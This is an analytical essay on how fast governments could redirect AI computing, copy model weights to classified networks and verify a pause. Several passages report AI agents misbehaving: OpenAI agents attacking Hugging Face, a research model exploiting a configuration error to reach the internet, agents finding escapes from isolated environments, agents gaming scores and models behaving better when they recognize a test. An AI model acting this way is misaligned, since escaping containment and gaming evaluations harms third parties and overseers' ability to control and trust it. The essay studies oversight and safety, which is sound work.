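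Some chips can only run finished models, because they lack the memory or software for training. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for the inference technology of Groq, which designs such chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since suggested that very fast inference should take up about a quarter of the computing in an AI cluster. If operators use specialized chips for that share, more of the world's AI hardware will be able to run agents but not train models.

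AI research now includes a good deal of work that can be spread across data centers, such as running agents. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day. Capacity to run agents has also grown faster than total computing power, by 4.6 times in a year against 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Existing data centers are therefore improving fastest at the work that is easiest to move.

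### An operator with 100,000 accelerators

A hypothetical company with 100,000 accelerators might use 30,000 to serve customers, 55,000 for experiments and other internal work, and 15,000 for one large training run. The training run's share is small because Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the finished model, made up a small share of research computing costs at three developers.

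The government asks for 30 percent of the machines, or 30,000, to run agents that search its software for security flaws. Taking them all from customers would shut the service down. Taking them all from experiments would stop 55 percent of that work without affecting customers or the training run. The company could also suspend the training run, which would free 15,000 machines, and take the other 15,000 from experiments. That would cut experiments by 27 percent and delay the next model by at least the length of the emergency.

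Sharing the loss proportionally would work badly, though it sounds fairer. It would take 9,000 accelerators from customers, 16,500 from experiments and 4,500 from the training run. Engineers split the model being trained across fixed groups of accelerators, so they would have to rearrange it before the run could continue on its remaining 10,500.

Loading the model would be quick. If the agents use a model the size of R1, each of the 3,750 machines needs its own 671-gigabyte copy, or about 2.5 petabytes in all. Storage as fast as DeepSeek's could supply this in about six minutes if the building's network could carry data that fast.

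The government's own data would take much longer. Suppose it has one petabyte of code and records at another site, with a link of 100 gigabits per second. One petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so

transfer time = (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) / (10¹¹ bits per second) = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

At 80 percent of the link's rated speed, it would take almost 28 hours. If stopping the old jobs and preparing the machines takes two hours, and starting the agents takes one more, then

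lead time = max(2, 22) + 1 = 23 hours.

The data transfer determines when the agents can start, so stopping the old jobs faster would not help. Sending the most important tenth of the data first would work better. That tenth would arrive in a little over two hours, and the agents could begin work about three hours after the order.

If the government wanted a new model instead, the same switch would hardly affect the lead time, because a large training run takes weeks or months.

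### DeepSeek's nightly switch

At least one developer has routinely moved machines between serving and research. DeepSeek used all the machines in its serving system for customers during peak daytime hours, then moved some of them to research and training at night. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's description of this practice, including figures for 24 hours in late February 2025, when the company served its models from an average of about 227 machines with eight GPUs each, or roughly 1,800 GPUs.

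DeepSeek did not publish how long it took to switch accelerators between inference and training, but it must have taken much less than a night, or there would have been no point in switching. This is good evidence that one operator can make the switch within hours.

The switch was also easy. All the machines used Nvidia H800 chips, the same company had written the software for both jobs, and its staff knew every evening what would run next. A government with an unfamiliar task would lack most of these advantages. Also, 1,800 GPUs is far fewer than the 220,000 at Colossus 1.

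### The COVID-19 supercomputing consortium

In March 2020, American supercomputer owners pooled their machines for research on the new coronavirus. The idea came from Dario Gil, who ran IBM's research division and proposed it by phone on March 17 to Michael Kratsios, the US government's chief technology officer. Within five days dozens of partners had joined, including national laboratories, universities, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *From animation to medicinal plants, COVID-19 HPC Consortium broadens scope* (2020). The White House effort became the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium.

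The partners announced the consortium on March 22. Three days later, Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DOE provides more detail on COVID-19 supercomputing consortium* (2020) reported that 16 systems with a combined capacity of more than 330 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second) would take part, and that researchers could already apply online for computing time. ADMIN Magazine's *COVID-19 HPC Consortium Seeks Resource Requests*, an early but undated report, counted 23 active projects. By July there were more than 65 projects, and capacity had grown to at least 485 petaflops, according to Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020).

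Applications therefore opened about eight days after the first phone call. The exact date of the first calculation is unclear, and a useful scientific result would have taken longer. Europe's shared supercomputing program moved at a similar pace, using a fast-track procedure for crises that it had planned long before. Its review committee began work on March 21, and the first applications arrived a couple of days later.

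The consortium is strong evidence that willing owners can agree quickly, but it pooled much less than its total of petaflops suggests. The supercomputers remained separate machines. Reviewers sent each project to a suitable system, and the owner ran it much like any other scientific job. These machines already served many outside researchers, so they had the necessary accounts, schedulers and support staff. The computing time was also free, which an IBM executive described to the trade publication DCD as one of the consortium's principles.

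*COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, a presentation by the National Science Foundation, which helped found the group, lists steps that would have made the consortium more effective, including preparing a review process, data, code and data-sharing agreements in advance. The consortium supported only open work that researchers could publish. Work on a secret model with secret data would need stricter checks on the machines and the people with access to them.

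### OpenAI's halts and restarts in 2026

Security checks can delay work when a developer's own models are the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of executing code "fairly quickly", then examined each remaining job to decide whether it could resume.

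OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned RL run and many jobs involving Astra, its next model, were still on hold. The Astra jobs could not resume until engineers moved them to more isolated environments. The large run restarted on August 28, at least four weeks after the first stop. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

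OpenAI halted training of its most capable models a second time on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Teams of agents then attacked the company's defenses and found previously unknown software flaws and ways out of their isolated environments, which OpenAI fixed. RL training and internal use of the models resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* adds that the models now practice browsing on stored copies of web pages.

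There was no general halt in late November. OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models on November 17, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), though it had earlier delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety requirements. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next large model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continue.

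The halts are poor evidence of how fast a state could start new work, because stopping work is much easier than starting it. OpenAI stopped some jobs at once but needed between 11 days and several weeks to restart the most important ones. It was restarting familiar jobs with its own staff, chips and software, which should be easier than starting a new job for a government. Most of the delay came from isolating the machines, testing them and monitoring the models. Saving files or changing the scheduler would have added very little.

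A government might need some of the same precautions, especially if it gave a powerful model access to sensitive networks. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors. At that rate, the hypothetical company would need another 6,000 accelerators to monitor 30,000 running agents. If the government had only 30,000 in total, 25,000 could run agents and the other 5,000 would monitor them.

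Some of this delay should not recur, because OpenAI has now built defenses that it lacked in July. The second halt was shorter than the hold on the largest run, but this does not prove that the company had become faster, because the two had different causes and covered different work. A state might also skip precautions in an emergency and accept the risk.

The first halt involved some redirection. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources toward safety. OpenAI also moved safety experiments to its new environments before other work. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Work on customer products continued throughout.

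### What the customers would lose

OpenAI could spare its customers because it chose to stop research. A government that needed a lot of computing might not have that choice. Even if engineers can switch the machines in hours, a serious objection to rapid redirection is that many people depend on what those machines already do. When American carmakers stopped making civilian cars in 1942, owners could keep driving the ones they had. A business that uses a model over the internet has no copy of its own, so it loses the service as soon as the machines move to another task.

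The best current figures for how a developer divides its computing come from Anthropic's stock-market filing. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at most 27 percent of this went to serving paying customers, up to 7 percent to free access to Claude, and at least 66 percent to training, research and internal use. These are shares of spending, so the chips themselves may be divided somewhat differently.

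On these figures, a government could take 30 percent of Anthropic's computing without taking any from customers. The company describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so this looks technically possible. But it would use almost half of the 66 percent that goes to research and internal use, including research on safety. That might be acceptable for a few weeks if the state wanted more work from an existing model, but to get a better model it would need those machines for research and would have more reason to take computing from customers.

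Taking 30 percent from paying customers is impossible, because their service uses at most 27 percent. Closing that service would stop revenue that averaged about $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), nearly 12,000 organizations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, many of them to write software and handle office work. Some could move, but only to a rival with spare machines. Anthropic has had more demand than it could meet, and it pays more for computing it rents at short notice.

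A developer may also be unable to hand over all the machines that run its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says the developers may not control that capacity or be able to move it to research. An order to the developer alone would then miss that capacity.

The state could take machines only from users other than the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. This approach would protect the developers' research and customers. But it would interrupt other services, and the state would have to make many operators' chips, storage and software work together.

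## Copying model weights and running them on government machines

A government could avoid some of this disruption by copying a developer's model and running the copy on its own machines. The developer could keep serving its customers with the original. Factories could not be copied this way, because workers had to learn the job even when the design came from elsewhere, as Ford's did when it made another company's aircraft engines under license. A model's weights already contain what it learned in training, so a copy run with the same software and settings can do everything the original can from its first day.

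### How long the copying takes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second,

copying time = (2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) / (10¹⁰ bits per second) = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

Copying the weights would take 33 minutes at 80 percent of the link's rated speed. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but even a file ten times as large would take less than four and a half hours at full speed.

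A state can therefore get a second copy of a model quickly, and the copying will rarely delay the rest of the work. But copying the weights doesn't add computing power. Venado, a US government supercomputer that runs an OpenAI model, has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which operates it. The Colossus 1 data center that Anthropic rents has roughly 220,000 GPUs, about 86 times as many. A copy on a machine like Venado could do the same tasks as the original, but far fewer of them at once.

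### What a model needs besides its weights

Weights are useless without serving software, which loads them onto AI chips, divides the calculation among the chips and handles users' requests. Engineers may first have to adapt this software to the government's chips. A government would need at least four machines with eight H100 GPUs each just to hold one copy of a two-terabyte model in GPU memory.

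Many of a model's safeguards are separate programs, such as classifiers, which are usually smaller models that check requests and answers for misuse. Under OpenAI's early 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, the company runs these safeguards itself and keeps updating the classifiers, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. OpenAI also provides engineers with security clearances to support the government's users. A government that took only the weights would have to replace these safeguards or do without them.

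The state would also need to monitor what the model does. Otherwise it would have little warning if an agent went beyond its task, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

Without tools, even a very capable model can only answer questions. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an anonymous US official says that in 20 minutes with Claude, which he pays for at home, he can do work that would take four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the military's platform for commercial AI models, he can't build agents or connect a model to his inbox. The platform also has no API, the interface through which other programs call a model. This is one person's impression, and the models differ as well as the tools, but it plausibly explains how a government could have good models and get much less out of them than an ordinary customer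 does.

Finally, someone has to fix the system when it breaks. The developer's staff know it best, but they may not be allowed into the building where the copy runs.

### Why classified networks take longer

A government can start quickly on work that involves no secrets, because it can use the developer's own service. For secret work, it usually wants the model on a classified network, which has no connection to the internet. The developer's engineers therefore cannot log in from their offices to repair a fault, and software that normally downloads components from the internet has to be repackaged.

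The accelerators must be inside the secure site, so the government has to buy new ones or take over a machine already there. Officials then have to accredit the system, which means testing it and formally accepting the remaining risk before anyone enters secrets into it. Only people with security clearances can install and maintain it. After the system is running, someone has to bring each update across the air gap, and officials may want to test it again.

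The US military grades the cloud systems that hold its data by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, while levels 6 and 7 cover classified networks.

#### Microsoft's service for intelligence agencies

In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on a network that only the US government could reach. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reports that the company had worked on the system for 18 months, which included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said his team wasn't sure how to build the system when they started in 2022.

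The service went live on May 2, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it, so it took at least 18 months to get the model to analysts for use on secret material. But Microsoft was the first to do this with a major language model, so others should be able to do it faster. In an emergency, the agencies might also have skipped part of the accreditation, since the model was already answering questions.

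#### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories to share, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). In May, OpenAI staff arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of the o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Scientists initially used the model for a wide range of research.

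The date Venado joined the classified network is less clear. Vox puts the move in August, while Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote on August 28 only that it had happened "earlier this year" and that o3 was now running there. Installation therefore took three to four months from the announcement, and classified service began within seven months of it.

This conversion was planned, not done in an emergency. Laboratory staff had already said in July 2024 that they intended to use Venado for classified work, and that this had been one of the goals when they acquired it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024). The wait from that statement was 13 months. The laboratory also had the building, the cleared staff and decades of experience running secret calculations.

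The move also cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using the machine, which is one reason Los Alamos is getting two more, Mission and Vision. The Department of Energy announced them in October 2025. Vox reported that they would start up in the summer of 2026, but the government now expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028, according to *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026). A state that needs new hardware to run its copy of the weights may therefore wait years, even though copying them takes minutes.

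#### The Pentagon's change of models in 2026

The most recent classified case began around the end of February 2026, when the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Claude from national security systems after its dispute with Anthropic. Within days, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that by May 1 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to bring AI to networks at levels 6 and 7.

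On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the work on Maven, the intelligence and targeting system built by Palantir, had moved "months ago". If that means at least two months, Maven was using the new models by early July, a little over four months after the order. Michael is a party to the dispute and has reason to make the change look successful, so his figures need independent confirmation.

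Replacing a model is also easier than installing the first one. Claude was already running in Maven, so the military had secure computers, trained users and connections to its data. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that the 2026 agreements let the Pentagon use existing secure clouds instead of building new infrastructure.

An unclassified deployment took longer. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Both models reached the platform only on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT had first gone through months of security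 testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

### Whether the delay has shrunk

| Case | Start | Working service | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies | Work began in late 2022 | Live on May 2, 2024, before accreditation | About 18 months |
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | Agreement announced January 30, 2025 | Installed in May; on a classified network by August 28 | 3 to 4 months; at most 7 months for classified work |
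| ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil (unclassified) | Promised in December 2025 | August 31, 2026 | Nearly 9 months |
| Replacing Claude on classified military systems | Order at the end of February 2026 | In Maven probably by early July; 90 percent of all work by September 10 | A little over 4 months; more than 6 months for 90 percent |

The classified cases suggest that the delay has shrunk from a year and a half to several months. They are hard to compare, though, because Microsoft's delay is counted from the start of engineering work, Los Alamos's from a public announcement and the Pentagon's from an order. The later projects also relied on hardware, secure networks and procedures that were already in place, so some of the work had been done in advance, as with the educational orders of the 1930s. A government without that preparation might still need a year or more.

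Classification alone probably doesn't explain the delays. GenAI.mil's models needed approval only for unclassified data, yet they took about twice as long to arrive as the replacement models in Maven. Urgency is probably one reason. The Pentagon had ordered Claude's removal from classified systems, whereas GenAI.mil users already had Gemini and could wait.

None of these installations was faster than the best wartime conversions. Refitting a typical American car plant probably took six months to two years, and the classified installations took between four months and a year and a half. Copying a model avoids the slow work of building a second one, but preparing a secure place to run it takes up much of the time saved. The comparison somewhat understates how fast governments could install AI, because all the recent cases took place without the pressure of a world war, and officials could approve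 systems much faster if they accepted more risk.

### How quickly a copy goes out of date

A copied model does not improve when the developer trains a better one. GPT-4 had been public for almost 14 months when Microsoft's service went live, although Microsoft may have installed a later version of it. Microsoft also kept the model static so that it could read secret files but not learn from them, which protects the secrets but prevents the model from improving through use.

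More recent models have become outdated at least as fast. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, then its latest, became available for government work on August 4, 2026, through a cloud service with federal security approval. The company released its GPT-6.2 models 15 weeks later. Suppose that a developer releases a new model every three months and the government needs seven months to install one on a classified network. By the time the copy is working, the developer will have released two newer models. If an established procedure cuts installation to one month, the government will have the latest model about two-thirds of the time.

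Flexible agreements help governments get newer models. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* says its deal with Los Alamos covered "o1 or another o-series model", so the laboratory could install o3 instead of the older o1. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that o3 scored 25 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, only months after o1 scored 2 percent. The 25 percent was OpenAI's own result from before the release, so the real gap may have been smaller, but the upgrade was probably still worth having.

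A copied model keeps its abilities as it ages. If it can find a certain kind of software flaw in August, it can still find it in November, so an old copy may be good enough for an emergency of a few weeks. Its age becomes a problem if an opponent is using newer models, or if people discover ways around its safeguards and nobody updates them.

A government could train its copy further on its own data, which takes much less computing than building a new model. But the altered weights might reveal secrets, so it could not share them freely with the developer. To build a true successor, it would also need the developer's training software and data, a large cluster and people who know how to use them. Michael's remedy for models becoming outdated is to buy from several companies, because the leading model changes "every month" or even every week.

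### Copies and the risk of theft

Each copy also gives thieves another target. If the chance of theft in a year at site *i* is *pᵢ*, and the risks are independent, then

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of theft is 10 percent at the developer's site and 2 percent at a well-guarded government site. One government copy raises the total risk from 10 to 11.8 percent. Ten copies at separate sites raise it to about 26 percent, even though each site is five times safer than the developer's. The loss would also be permanent, because nobody can recall a stolen file.

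Governments can add to the risk of weights being stolen, but they can also reduce it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. If a government also helped protect the developer's original weights, the total risk could fall. That protection would take time, however, and a state in a hurry might copy the weights first.

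Security rules may also forbid the fastest way of making a copy. The 27-minute transfer needs a network link between the developer and the destination, and classified networks exist partly to prevent such links. At Los Alamos, the model was carried in briefcases instead. If that journey took a full day, it would be about 54 times slower than the link, but the whole installation took months, so banning the link would add little delay. Guarding the copy after it arrives is a bigger burden, because the precautions that keep thieves out also keep out many of the engineers who could maintain the model.

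Theft is not a concern for models with openly published weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, since anyone may download them. Nvidia is one of the eight companies with Pentagon agreements. A government can keep using an open model even if the company withdraws its help, but the most capable models are not open. For those, the government depends on what the developer is willing to hand over, and OpenAI says it is not giving the Pentagon any version without safeguards.

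## Whether there is a known product to switch to

A government that has computers, a model and a secure site still has to decide what to produce with them. In the Second World War, the army or navy usually decided this by giving the factory a design. Paul Wooton, head of a national association of trade editors, told the War Production Board conference in February 1942 that manufacturers had to freeze many weapon designs and that "it is then only a question of quantity". Freezing a design means refusing further changes so a factory can keep making identical copies with the same tools.

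Wooton was rallying his fellow editors and made the job sound easier than it was. But freezing a design made sense when time mattered more than quality. Nelson, the Board's chairman, told the same audience that a weapon made right away was worth ten made in 1943. Freezing also made output predictable, because a second identical plant with the same staff and materials could make the same number of guns.

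Doubling the computing behind an AI project may produce much less than double the results. The gain depends on what the state wants, and the table gives rough judgments for five purposes.

| Purpose | Is the task specified? | How to measure success | Extra computing it could use now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping or slowing development | Yes, once a government sets a limit | Evidence that nobody exceeds the limit | Almost none |
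| Defending computer networks | Largely | Confirmed flaws that owners have fixed | A lot, until repairs fall behind |
| Alignment research | Only for known failures | Tests that stand in for real behavior | Some for known failures; unclear for the rest |
| Evaluation and auditing | Only for behavior someone has thought to test | Failures found, though a clean result may mean a weak test | A lot, especially for rare failures |
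| Building more capable AI sooner | The general method is known, the final design is not | Scores on tests of ability | Probably more than any state could supply |

### Stopping or slowing development

A developer can stop its own work almost at once, as OpenAI did in 2026. A government can easily write a rule against it, such as a ban on training runs above a certain number of calculations. But the ban would leave computers idle, so the government would also have to decide how to use them.

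In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, and colleagues include that decision in what they call "pacing". They would first define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed one, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but say their version will be impossible without preparation now.

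It is much harder for rival states to check that both have slowed down. Plan A is the most detailed recent proposal for solving this problem. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published it in July as *AI 2040*, a scenario they recommend rather than predict. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains how the deal would work. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments would order those companies to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. They would find existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centers, which are hard to hide. The planners estimate that this would locate 98.5 percent of the chips, and that a state secretly using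 the rest would need more than a decade to set off runaway AI progress. The governments would then move the chips to audited data centers, or "whitesites", where each side could inspect the other's work.

Transport would probably be the easy part. If each machine in the Colossus 1 data center holds eight of the site's roughly 220,000 GPUs and weighs 130 kilograms, the machines together weigh about 3,600 tonnes, or around 180 truckloads of 20 tonnes each. But the new site would need as much electricity and cooling as the old one, and building it could take years. Most chips are already in very large data centers, so it would be faster to turn those into whitesites and move only the chips from smaller sites. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes the plan in roughly this way, as declarations and retrofits covering about 99 percent of the world's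 AI computing.

The retrofits would include network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable for inspectors to check. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on traffic between a data center and the outside world would add less than 0.01 percent to the cost of the data center, or less than $1 million for a $10 billion data center. Taps on traffic inside it would add 0.2 to 1.5 percent, or $20 million to $150 million. Inspectors would probably have to sample the inside traffic because there is too much to record.

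Inspectors could also limit how fast the machines exchange data. The machines could still run finished models, but training a large one would be very slow. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a minimal working version of such a limit on real hardware.

These costs are small, but the equipment is not ready. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is testing a system that repeats calculations to check what the chips did, using one rack of H200 GPUs. Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring devices, and a government-funded team tries to defeat them. A rack usually holds a few dozen GPUs, so these pilots are thousands of times smaller than Colossus 1.

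Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years. This looks optimistic, because according to the project's own assessment, as Friedman reports it, many essential systems do not exist and core work on physical inspection has not started or is behind schedule. Friedman adds that each side would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and the other side's first declaration of what it owns. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* also doubts that the plan is politically realistic, likening it to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside self-interest. A state could stop its own developers within days, but a stop that a rival could verify might therefore take as long as the slower wartime conversions.

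### Defending computer networks

Network defense comes closer to wartime production because the state knows what it needs, which is to find and fix flaws in its software before an attacker uses them. An agent can often prove that a flaw is real by using it to break into a test copy of the system. After the repair, the agent can try the same attack again to test the repair.

Searching for software flaws can use a lot of computing because thousands of agents can examine different programs at once. Current models are also good at this work. Fist and colleagues describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of cybersecurity.

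OpenAI could repair the flaws that agents found in its own defenses, but a government depends on software that belongs to thousands of companies and agencies. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents confirm 1,000 flaws a day while the owners can test and install 200 repairs. After 30 days, 24,000 flaws would remain unrepaired, and using more computing to find flaws would only add to the backlog. A list of these flaws would also be valuable to an attacker who stole it. Extra computing could help write and test the repairs, but somebody would still have to install them in hospitals, power stations and other places that cannot simply switch off their computers.

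### Alignment research

Much of Plan A depends on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In the mid-2030s, the two governments would stop at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts and spend roughly ten years using huge numbers of them to solve alignment. That would work only if applying a great deal of computing to alignment research produced progress.

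*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a test of a small part of this idea at Anthropic. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix ten known failures in small open models, one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request to get past a model's refusals.

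Each agent studied earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests. The agents could read one another's results, and they kept trying for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. For each benchmark,

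share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent could not score well by ignoring one of the benchmarks. A method that closes 50 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 2 percent on a third would score 17 percent, compared with 34 percent under an ordinary average. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

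For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behavior in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that runs simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct from a model.

#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers.

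The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have done well partly by luck. A stronger result is that human guidance made no clear difference. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

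In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on a Petri audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive for 2,400 training examples, but much of a developer's alignment training deals with other problems, so the result does not mean that 60 hours of automated work could replace nearly all of it.

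#### How much computing the work could use

Anthropic's blog gives the same study a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the word "well-characterized" in the paper's title is an important qualification. People had already named each failure and built tests for it, so the agents had something like a product specification. Chen and colleagues warn that the findings may not carry over to open-ended research whose results are hard to check. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

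The study also used very little computing. It produced 1,601 methods, and training took half an hour for each, or about 800 GPU-hours in total. A company that redirected 30,000 accelerators could supply that in less than two minutes. The total excludes the computing needed to score the models and run the agents, and week-long runs on two larger models needed more, but the experiment still used a tiny fraction of what a state could redirect.

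More chips would not speed up this kind of work in proportion. The agents learned from earlier attempts, so they could not run all the experiments at once. They also tended to settle on the same approach. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on improved versions of its own answers, so a thousand more agents might mostly have repeated one another. Larger training sets did not raise the scores either. Extra computing would probably help more with studying large models or failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days.

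Other alignment problems have no benchmark. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes earlier work on overseeing models that are smarter than people. In that study, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that they outperformed human researchers. This problem is harder and more relevant, but researchers could still score the answers. The blog also reports that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents, which is a reason for caution about putting thousands of them to work on alignment.

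Some researchers work mainly on theory. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter called computing "basically useless" for the kind of alignment theory they considered promising, and expected this to remain true for decades. This claim seems too strong if AI systems can soon contribute to theory themselves, since running them takes computing. But the people in charge would still need a way to tell a good theory from a persuasive but wrong one.

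Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, even with clear scores. In most cases, agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method. On problems without a reliable score, cheating and honest mistakes would be harder to detect, and more computing could produce more unreliable research.

### Evaluation and auditing

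Evaluation can use extra computing more easily than alignment research can, because testers can run the same test many times without waiting for a new idea. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* each time it does a certain task. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss the problem is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, testers need about

*n* = 3 / *p*.

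A failure that happens once in a million tasks takes about three million tests to find. If each test produces 10,000 tokens, a machine running at the 22,300 tokens a second that LMSYS measured would need almost 16 days. The 3,750 machines that hold 30,000 accelerators could together finish in about six minutes. Checking the answers would take more computing, but in this case a large redirection could still give a useful result the same day.

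Adding machines speeds up testing less when tasks are long. If a failure appears only after three days of work, testing for it takes at least three days, however many machines are used. Testers also have to know which failures to look for. Chen and colleagues list new and rare failures among the main obstacles to automated alignment, because nobody has built benchmarks for them. They suggest training a model to predict such failures from earlier generations of models, but this is still a research proposal.

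A test that finds no problems can also mislead if the model recognizes the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected training methods that made a model more likely to notice that it was being tested. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a centralized AI project have a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. More computing would give that team more data, but it would not determine which disasters to test for or how much risk the government should accept.

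### Building more capable AI sooner

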